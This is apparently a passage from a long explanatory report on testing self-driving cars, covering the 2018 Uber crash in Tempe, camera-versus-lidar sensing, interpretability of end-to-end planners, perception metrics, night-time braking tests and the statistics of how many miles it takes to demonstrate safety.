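| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, early enough for the car to stop. The software lost this time because of how it predicted movement. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane, but it assigned no goal to unknown objects. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

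The software therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object with no known speed, and predicted that she would stay where she was. When her classification stayed the same for long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like a car or a cyclist. She was walking across the lanes towards the Volvo's path.

Even if the software had correctly labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber had not designed it to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

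The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a crash required exceeding either limit, the software waited one second to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

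The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how these choices affected the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Immediate braking at the full 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20. But with Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little. Uber later raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

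The operator was supposed to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight stretch of road.

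### Where the fault lay in Tempe

The perception system detected an object and tracked it until the crash. Its error was failing to recognise that the object was a pedestrian. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is an unusual sight and shares some features with a cyclist, which may explain why the system's labels changed, although the NTSB did not establish the cause.

The rules for using the labels turned that error into a wrong prediction. Engineers had designed the software to discard an object's past positions whenever its label changed, to treat unknown objects as stationary, and to make no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They could have fixed these rules without a better network. If the software had kept Herzberg's past positions each time her label changed, they would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane.

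Uber had also removed other safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving because the two radar systems could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its standard system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. A few months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras that could have shown whether operators were inattentive, but it rarely checked the recordings.

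Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians, and its training prepared operators for them. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

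After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to remove the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, a later version started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. That version also recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

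### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and most other robotaxi developers add lidar and radar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, considers the extra sensors too expensive, harder to scale up and unnecessary, according to Contrary Research (2025). In August 2025 he also argued that they make a car less safe, asking in a post reproduced by Electrek (2025), "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to improve safety. Electrek cites reports that Musk overruled Tesla engineers who had wanted to keep radar.

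Musk was responding to Uber's chief executive, who had said that all of Uber's self-driving partners combined the three sensors. Teslarati reports that the executive thought this was right but allowed that it might prove wrong. Musk also claimed that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because their sensors disagreed. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo later carried passengers on freeways, until the construction-zone incidents.

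Waymo argues for more sensors because they fail in different conditions. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*, Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that cameras alone may roughly match human drivers but argues that such systems stop improving too early. Cameras have difficulty with low light, dust and blocked lenses, among other things. Motional, another robotaxi developer, agrees with Waymo. Mathews (2025) reports in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai also regards lidar and radar as important to safety "under all conditions".

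Musk's question about sensor disagreement needs an answer, because the rule for resolving it changes the errors the car makes. Suppose that at night a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 and each produce one false detection per 1,000 miles.

- If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, and the misses are independent, it misses only 1 in 10,000. But it brakes for nothing about twice per 1,000 miles.
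- If it brakes only when both agree, false detections almost disappear, but it misses about 2 pedestrians in 100.
- If lidar misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, perhaps because the same parked cars hide them, the either-sensor rule misses 1 in 200. The benefit falls from a hundredfold reduction to a halving.

A network can learn how much weight to give each sensor in different conditions, which works better than a fixed rule if the training covers those conditions. Disagreement between sensors is therefore a problem to solve in software and a weak reason to discard a sensor's data. Tesla's stronger argument is cost, since a cheaper system can go into many more cars.

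The Tempe crash offers evidence both for and against adding radar and lidar to cameras. Radar and lidar detected Herzberg more than 5 seconds before the impact, while she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before. But the system first changed its classification of her when lidar's label replaced the radar's, and having three kinds of sensor did not prevent her death. The recording is also weak evidence against modern cameras, because it dates from 2018 and investigators who visited the site at night found the site considerably brighter than it looked in a similar recording from another camera in the car.

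Waymo's much longer driverless record does not settle whether cameras alone are enough, because its cars differ from Tesla's in their maps, software and roads as well as their sensors. In a supervised Tesla, a person can sometimes make up for a camera blinded by the sun. A driverless car that has only cameras must rely on the same kind of sensor that the glare has impaired. Someone judging such a car should therefore ask for results in darkness, glare and dirt, and for evidence of how it stops when its cameras fail. The US investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility concerns the same weakness.

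### Finding the fault in an end-to-end system

The Tempe crash also shows how information can be lost between the parts of a conventional system. The software had recorded Herzberg's positions, but a rule written by engineers kept the prediction step from using them. An end-to-end network can work without such a rule, passing on many learned numbers instead of a short list of labels. Training can adjust its early layers to keep whatever information improves the car's planned path.

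Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, favors end-to-end AI partly because some driving decisions are hard to write as rules, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. His examples include deciding whether to drive around a puddle and judging whether an animal intends to cross. But he has also said that Tesla's older, modular software was much easier to debug, according to Understanding AI.

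When a modular car hits a pedestrian, engineers can check each stage to find the first error. A single network may have no readable stages to check. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) says that engineers then repeatedly revise the training data and retrain the network, guided mainly by best guesses. Some developers instead train several smaller networks together, which Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* calls "modular" rather than "monolithic" end-to-end. Engineers can check the intermediate outputs of this design, but only if people can interpret them.

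Even knowing which scenes to examine is difficult. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) notes that a planner can make an unsafe decision in a harmless-looking scene and may get through a dangerous one without failing. Its method estimates which parts of the camera images most influenced the planned path. In tests on three end-to-end planners, patterns in these estimates helped to predict collisions, including in scenes not used to develop the method. The patterns can direct engineers to risky cases, but they do not by themselves explain what the network did wrong.

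Motzkus and Bernhard try to explain what happens inside the network. Just before it scores its candidate paths, the network holds a set of numbers, x, that summarises the scene. They train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite these numbers as x ≈ Dz, where D is a dictionary of patterns and z gives the strength of each. The dictionary has more patterns than there are numbers in x, but only a few entries in z may differ from zero, which encourages each pattern to represent one recognisable thing. The researchers inspect the scenes that activate a pattern most strongly, then set the pattern's strength to its average value and measure how the path scores change.

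Suppressing a pattern tests whether it affects the driving or merely accompanies it. When Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed patterns linked to faulty behaviour, the networks scored better on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. This is good evidence that the patterns influence the networks' decisions. It doesn't show that the method finds every fault, and a pattern that causes faults in one scene may help in another.

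Other researchers look for the causes of mistakes without examining the inside of the network. *CorrectAD* (2025) describes a system in which a language model uses video from six cameras and the planned path to judge whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused a collision. This can help engineers choose what training data to add, but the answer is an inference from the video, and the three options do not include a planner that recognised everything and still chose badly.

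Some end-to-end models also explain their driving in words. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that such explanations can hide the real mechanism, and that good overall scores can conceal shortcuts. Suppose the cars in the next lane were also stopping in nearly all the training examples with a red light. A network could learn to stop when those cars stop, pass most tests, and still produce explanations that mention only the light. Engineers could expose the shortcut by removing the other cars from a recorded scene and leaving the light red. If the network now plans to drive on, it was relying on the other cars.

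## Testing perception on recorded data and test tracks

Engineers can test perception long before a car drives itself on public roads. They replay sensor recordings in which people or software have labelled the objects, and compare the network's output with the labels. They can also drive a real car towards a dummy on a closed track. Recordings supply thousands of scenes, but the network's output cannot change how the recorded car moves. Track tests use the car's real sensors and brakes, but they cover very few scenes.

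### What a detection score counts

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Both depend on the confidence threshold. The example street in the first section had four real people and three wrong candidates:

| Threshold | People reported | False detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 | 0 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
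| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 2 | 4/6 | 4/4 |

Average precision combines all thresholds into one number. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the area under the curve of precision against recall. To calculate it here, we go down the candidates from the highest score and note the precision each time a real person appears, which gives 1, 1, 1 and 4/6. Each person adds a quarter to recall, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) / 4, or 0.92. Researchers usually multiply this by 100 and average it over classes such as cars and cyclists to get the mean average precision.

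The average precision score of 92 summarizes performance across many confidence thresholds, but a car runs at only one. If the developer sets it at 0.65, this car misses one person in four. Average precision also depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether detections with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

Results also depend on the rule for what counts as finding an object. A common rule requires the predicted box and the true box to share at least 70 percent of the space they cover together, so a box for a four-metre car fails if it is three-quarters of a metre too far forward. On nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, researchers instead measure the distance between the centres of the boxes. Schreier and colleagues allowed one metre, so the same box would pass.

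### When a detector misses 1 percent of frames

A pedestrian in view for 3 seconds, at 10 frames a second, appears in 30 frames. If a detector misses 1 percent of frames, then over 1,000 such pedestrians it misses 300 of 30,000 frames.

If the detector has an independent 1 percent chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, then over 30 frames it will miss about 260 of the 1,000 pedestrians at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26 percent). Nearly all of these misses last only a tenth of a second, a gap that a tracker can bridge. The chance that the detector misses a given pedestrian for five frames in a row is about 1 in 400 million.

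If the misses occur in consecutive frames, the same 300 misses could involve only ten people, each missed in all 30 frames. The car may hit those ten people, even though the per-frame score is unchanged.

Shorter runs of missed frames can also be dangerous, depending on when they happen. A car travelling at 15 metres per second is 45 metres from the place where a pedestrian will be in its path 3 seconds later. If it misses the pedestrian in the first 20 frames, only 15 metres remain, and it needs emergency braking to stop. Software may add to the delay. Schreier and colleagues' test system, for example, passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. The per-frame rate is therefore less useful than the share of pedestrians the system had not detected by the last moment the car could stop.

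### Fog, snow and failing sensors

To test detectors cheaply in bad conditions, researchers add simulated snow, fog or sensor faults to clear-weather recordings. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 27 such corruptions. In snow, a camera-only detector's mean average precision fell from 41.65 to 5.73. A lidar detector's score fell only from 59.28 to 55.90 in snow, but it fell to 20.84 when the lidar lost part of its field of view.

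Song and colleagues' own detector, which uses both sensors, did only slightly worse in snow, with its score falling from 70.52 to 69.00. However, they had trained its image network on the same kinds of corruption. The result shows that a developer can prepare for a known problem, but it is weak evidence about problems nobody anticipated.

*MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six detectors that combine cameras and lidar. A good score on clean data was a poor predictor of how well a detector handled faults. Losing one camera reduced performance only slightly, but simultaneous faults in several sensors reduced it a lot. Fog had little effect at the two lowest levels of severity, but scores dropped sharply at the third. A car that passes a test in light fog may therefore fail in somewhat thicker fog.

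Detectors can perform differently in simulated fog than in real fog. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded about 700 km of winter driving in Beijing and tested detectors trained only on clear conditions. A camera detector scored 7.9 for cars in real fog, but between 22.7 and 38.8 in simulated fog, depending on the simulation method. A lidar detector scored higher in real fog (37.6) than in simulated fog (24.4). The real and simulated sets show different scenes, which may explain part of the gap, but a developer who relied on the simulated fog would have trusted the camera detector far too much.

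Adding corruptions to recorded data is a good way to find out which sensor a detector depends on. It cannot establish how often the detector would fail in a real winter, partly because the severity levels Song and colleagues used don't correspond to measured snowfall or visibility.

### Moving to another city

In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a camera detector only on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested it in Boston, where its mean average precision was 10.18. Adding computer-generated Boston-style images raised it only to 13.06. Singapore supplies fewer than half of the dataset's training samples, so some of the poor result may come from having less data rather than from the change of city.

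Researchers also test planned paths on recorded scenes, by counting how often a path would have led to a collision. In *RoCA* (2025), one planner trained in Boston and tested in Singapore had a collision rate of 0.114 percent. A method designed to help planners trained in one city work in another cut the rate to 0.096 percent. Both rates are from Singapore, so they don't show how much the move from Boston raised the collision rate.

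Detectors do worse in a new place partly for mundane reasons. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) traced most of the drop in performance between regions to differences in car size. The sensors see a car from one side, so the network has to estimate its length from its training data, and a network trained on German cars will probably misjudge a large American pickup. Adjusting for the average size of local cars removed much of the error.

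These research networks learned from a few hours of driving. A commercial fleet has far more data, so a robotaxi would probably lose less accuracy in a new city. But a score from one city is still poor evidence of performance in another, so an examiner should ask for results from the places in the car's operational design domain.

### Collections of rare scenes

Ordinary recordings contain few of the situations that cause trouble, so Waymo published 4,021 segments of unusual driving, including animals on the road, cyclists losing control and people directing traffic. To find such scenes in one set of 6.4 million miles, the company used automatic rules to pick out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, or 0.03 percent of the total (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*).

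The dataset tests the path a system plans rather than the list of objects it detects. For each scene, raters chose three possible five-second paths and scored them from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If a system's path closely follows a rated path, it gets that path's score. The score drops the further the system's path strays, but never below 4. The best of the six entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail averaged 7.99.

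The minimum of 4 makes that average hard to interpret. In one example, a model turned right where every rated path turned left, and it still received a 4. An average of 7.99 could mean that a model scored about 8 in every scene, or that it scored 8.4 in nine scenes out of ten and did something completely wrong in the tenth.

Such a collection can be used to test how a system handles situations that would hardly appear in a random sample. Because Waymo chose the scenes for being rare, the results don't measure how often the system fails on the road. The collection may also lack some scenes that Waymo's own software misread, since many of the automatic rules relied on that software's labels.

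### Children and adults

A detector's average miss rate over all pedestrians can hide a group that it often misses. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight research detectors on four datasets. On average, the miss rate was 20.14 percent higher for children than for adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had weaker evidence because only 7 percent of its 589 labelled people, or about 41, were children. Missing one more child would have raised the miss rate for children by over 2 percentage points.

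Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that hiding a person's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. Parked cars hide an adult's lower body and may hide most of a child.

Size probably explains part of the difference in miss rates between children and adults, because a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. The difference still matters, because the car needs the same distance to stop for either. These were research detectors working on camera images, so the results don't show that any particular production car misses children more often, but they give an examiner good reason to ask for miss rates by age at the threshold the car uses, and for the number of children in the test.

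### Altered signs on production cars

A test of a complete car can give a very different result from a test of a network. Researchers had shown that stickers on a road sign could hide it from research networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the method on four production car models, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). The stickers had an effect in only 2 of 30 test combinations, or 6.67 percent, while the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent.

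One likely reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker has to hide the sign every time the car could detect it. If the sticker had a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each of 20 independent frames, it would have only a 12 percent chance of hiding it in all of them. This memory also makes false signs more harmful, because a single false detection persists.

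The tests covered two kinds of sign, with stickers designed to fool research networks. They show that attack success rates measured on a network can greatly overstate the danger to a car. But they don't rule out a sticker that works reliably on one model of car, since the two successful combinations worked every time.

### Braking for a dummy at night

Track tests cover sensors, software and brakes together. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, tested the automatic emergency braking of three 2023 models in the dark. An adult-sized dummy crossed in front of each car as the car approached at 25 mph. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reduction with low beams. The 20 lux lighting is the level federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

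| Car | Added lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

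Reflective strips on the limbs, like those on road workers' clothing, help human drivers recognise a moving person. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all for a dummy wearing them. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's earlier night-time test, so a good rating did not ensure good performance with different clothing and lighting. Speed also matters. In IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, none of the cars rated "advanced" avoided the dummy in the 37 mph test where it moved parallel to the road.

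Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians at night. In tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. High-visibility clothing had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. AAA tested only four vehicles.

The crash record fits the weak night-time results. IIHS found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads.

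Emergency braking is a separate function from an automated driving system, so these figures don't apply to robotaxis. The test method can still be used, because an examiner can put a dummy in reflective clothing in front of any car. A failure on the track proves that the car has a weakness, but passing with one dummy at one speed on an otherwise empty track is much weaker evidence that it has none.

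### Weighting errors by their effect on the car's path

Average precision counts a missed pedestrian behind a fence the same as one in front of the car. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed scoring a detection error by how much it changes the plan. The planner runs twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The difference between the two plans is

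KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the planner gives to each option with the true objects, and q is the probability with the detected ones. Suppose the planner would brake with probability 0.9 and drive on with probability 0.1, and a missed pedestrian reverses these figures. The score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. A missed car that leaves the plan unchanged scores 0.

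*Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objected that when perception is tested with a planner, the result depends on which planner the tester uses. It proposed measuring the error in the estimated distance to an object, which requires no planner.

Schreier and colleagues compared both approaches with average precision. They connected each of 16 lidar detectors to the same planner, ran it on 36 simulated routes, and calculated how closely each score correlated with the number of collisions. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

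| Score | Correlation with simulated collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with more weight on nearby objects | 0.955 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 |

The planner-based scores did worst, although Schreier and colleagues used only one planner and simpler scores than the 2020 formula. Scoring a detector on recorded data took about four minutes, compared with three days for the simulated drives.

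*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also supports using distance. It proposes a score that penalises a box for leaving part of an object uncovered or placing the object too far away. The score's correlation with simulated collisions was 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision, though the researchers were testing a score they had designed themselves. They also trained an end-to-end planner to give more weight to the side of an object nearest the car. The collision rate of its planned paths on recorded data fell by 29.7 percent, even though its standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.43 to 51.46.

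For end-to-end systems, testers often score the path itself, traditionally by its distance from the one the human driver took. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no significant relation between that distance and performance in simulated driving. A newer score did much better:

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

N stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, D for staying on the drivable surface, T for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and P for progress. If N or D is zero, the whole score is zero. The score's rank correlation with simulated driving was 0.90, but this is based on only eight systems, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

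The simulated driving score also rewards finishing the route and penalises driving too slowly. Progress predicted the score well (0.83), but collision avoidance did so poorly (0.45). The system that was best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road came fifth of the eight because it drove too cautiously. A metric that predicts a driving score can therefore still be a poor guide to safety.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found even weaker agreement between recorded-data scores and simulated driving than earlier studies had. Small errors can build up once a car follows its own path, and a fixed recording does not capture this. The case for distance-weighted scores is therefore stronger for object detectors than for whole driving systems. That case also rests on simulated collisions, and a correlation helps to rank systems but does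 not convert a score into crashes per mile.

### Reading a claimed score

Suppose a developer states that its car "detects 99 percent of pedestrians". Someone judging the claim should ask:

- **At what threshold?** The figure is presumably recall, so it needs the number of false detections per mile at the same threshold.
- **Of frames or of people?** Thirty frames of one person are not thirty separate tests. Ask how many people the detector found too late for the car to stop.
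- **What counted as a detection?** Find out how accurate the box had to be, and whether the test left out distant or half-hidden people.
- **Where, and in what conditions?** The cities, lighting and weather should match the operational design domain, with real fog and snow if the car will drive in them.
- **Had the network seen the test before?** Training on the same scenes, or on the same simulated faults, inflates the score.
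- **Which people did it miss?** Ask for separate results for children, wheelchair users and people in reflective clothing, with the number of people in each group.
- **Did the misses matter?** Ask how many were close to the car's path, and who checked that the metric predicts collisions.
- **Is it the same system?** The sensors, network and software version in the test should be those in the car.

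## How many miles it takes to measure a rare error

Tests on recordings and tracks can reveal a weakness, but they are far too small to show how often a car will kill someone. The direct way to find out is to drive the car and count deaths. Human drivers in the United States have about one death per 91 million miles, so even a bad automated driver will usually drive a long way without a death.

### What a clean record proves

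Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

With no deaths in n miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. After 30 million miles without a death, the limit is one death per 10 million miles, roughly nine times the human rate.

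If the car's death rate were above the limit, there would have been at least a 95 percent chance of a death over those miles. This doesn't mean the car is 95 percent likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the car beforehand.

The same formula gives the number of miles needed to show that cars meet a target death rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that this would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A stricter target, such as the earlier estimate of 0.37 deaths per 100 million miles for sober people in newer cars on city streets, would require about 800 million miles without a death.

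Even a good car can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the human average would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times safer would have a 74 percent chance.

### Measuring a rate or a small improvement

Once deaths occur, the precision of the estimate depends on their number. The random variation in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the 95 percent margin is 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20 percent requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

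To show that a car is safer than human drivers, the miles needed are

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

where h is the human death rate and r is the car's. The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the car safer at 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of recognising a real improvement. A car that is 20 percent safer needs 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 the answer falls to 5 billion, but then the test misses the improvement half the time.

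Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to prove than large ones. Kalra and Groves would release the cars at a 10 percent improvement, but demonstrating an improvement of that size would take about 51 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for less severe events:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
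|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Fleets are now much larger than in 2016. At the same speed and hours, 4,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under four months, but 11 billion miles would still take 13 years. A fleet that size is normally already carrying passengers, so the evidence comes after the decision to release the cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among specialists, compares this with aviation, where accident statistics show in retrospect that most large airliners are safe, but a regulator has to judge a new type before those statistics exist.

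Testing perception on labelled recordings would also take an impractical amount of data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that demonstrating directly that perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion images, even under its most favourable assumptions, which include one image per 10 metres driven and a car ten times safer than a human driver. Labelling them by hand would cost over €1 trillion. Automatic labelling would be much cheaper, but then errors in the labels could hide errors in the network.

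### Updates and easy roads

These calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. They treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They also require miles that the car drove without human help. If a safety operator intervened, engineers have to work out what would have happened otherwise.

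Software updates break the assumption of constant risk. A new version may fix one fault and introduce another, so strictly speaking the count of miles starts again at zero. A developer that updates its software every few weeks may never drive 275 million miles with one version. Discarding all the old miles wastes evidence, since most of the system may be unchanged, but keeping them all assumes that the update did no harm.

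The type of road matters just as much. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and 1 percent of those miles are in construction zones. That is only 2.75 million miles, so the upper limit on the death rate in construction zones is 109 per 100 million miles. The fleet could match human drivers overall and still have a death rate in construction zones a hundred times the human average for all roads. If it then moved to a city with more roadworks, its old record would be a poor guide to its safety there.

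### Many kinds of rare event

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes another difficulty, the heavy tail. A car can encounter a huge number of different unusual situations, each so rare that it may never appear in the training data, but together they can account for much of the risk. Koopman compares this to studying lottery payouts from a sample of a million Powerball tickets, which will almost certainly contain no grand prize because the odds of winning one are 1 in 292 million.

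Some of these situations involve only familiar objects whose meaning depends on context, as with the traffic cones stacked on a lorry. One of Koopman's examples is a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole.

A hypothetical example shows why the tail of rare hazards matters. Two cars each cause one death per 100 million miles. The first car's deaths come from ten hazards that each kill once per billion miles, while the second's come from a thousand hazards that each kill once per 100 billion miles. Over 275 million miles, each car would cause about three deaths. Fixing the three faults behind them would cut the first car's risk by up to 30 percent, but the second's by only 0.3 percent.

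The 3/n limit still holds despite the heavy tail, because it covers deaths from all causes together. But the heavy tail undermines the plan of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on, a plan Koopman had already criticised in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). Koopman adds that retraining does not always fix a known fault, and suspects that end-to-end networks make this problem worse.

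It is still unclear how heavy the tail is. A network that learns from one odd situation may handle many similar ones better, so fixes in practice could remove more risk than the example suggests. Koopman accepts that developers need not catch every case, only enough to make the remaining risk tolerable, but doubts that they will get there soon. A developer can provide evidence by reporting how often its cars still fail in ways it has not seen before. If that rate does not fall as the cars drive more miles, fixing individual cases is not working.

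### Counting crashes instead of deaths

A common reply to the RAND figures is to count something more frequent. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will keep many crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. Bishop read the RAND graph as showing that about a million crash-free miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each.

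The argument works only if the automated car's crashes are about as deadly as those of human drivers. The 2013 figures imply about 174 reported crashes for every death. Suppose an automated car halves the number of crashes by avoiding minor bumps, but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian and hits them without braking. If its average crash is three times as likely to kill, deaths rise by half despite the lower crash rate.

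Injuries are a better substitute for deaths than crashes are, because they exclude most minor bumps. Serious injuries are better still, but they take more miles to count. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 percent of crashes and 25 percent of injuries involving human drivers go unreported, so a developer that records every scrape will look worse next to them than it is. Frequent events help detect a bad system early, but a low crash rate alone cannot establish a low death rate.

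### Combining miles with earlier evidence

Unlike the 3/n formula, Bayesian methods include what engineers knew before the first mile. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate, and adjust these probabilities as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when there are few or no deaths, the choice of prior largely determines the answer.

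Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the car meets its design goal", and then takes the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with that belief.

In their example, the design goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor wants 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are. Before a clean record, the worst case is that a car that misses the goal is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car is hardest to tell from a good one. The calculation then goes as follows:

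1. A prior confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good. The target of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so the miles must multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11.
2. A good car is e^((h − g)n) times as likely as a bad one to drive n miles without a death. Here h is the human rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and g is the goal, a hundredth of that.
3. Setting this equal to 2.11 gives n = ln(2.11) / (h − g), or 69 million miles.

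That is a quarter of the RAND figure. With only 10 percent prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The table adds a middle case and gives the miles required by the same formula after one death.

| Starting point | Miles with no deaths | Total miles with one death |
|---|---|---|
| No prior evidence (standard method) | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% confident that the car meets the goal | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
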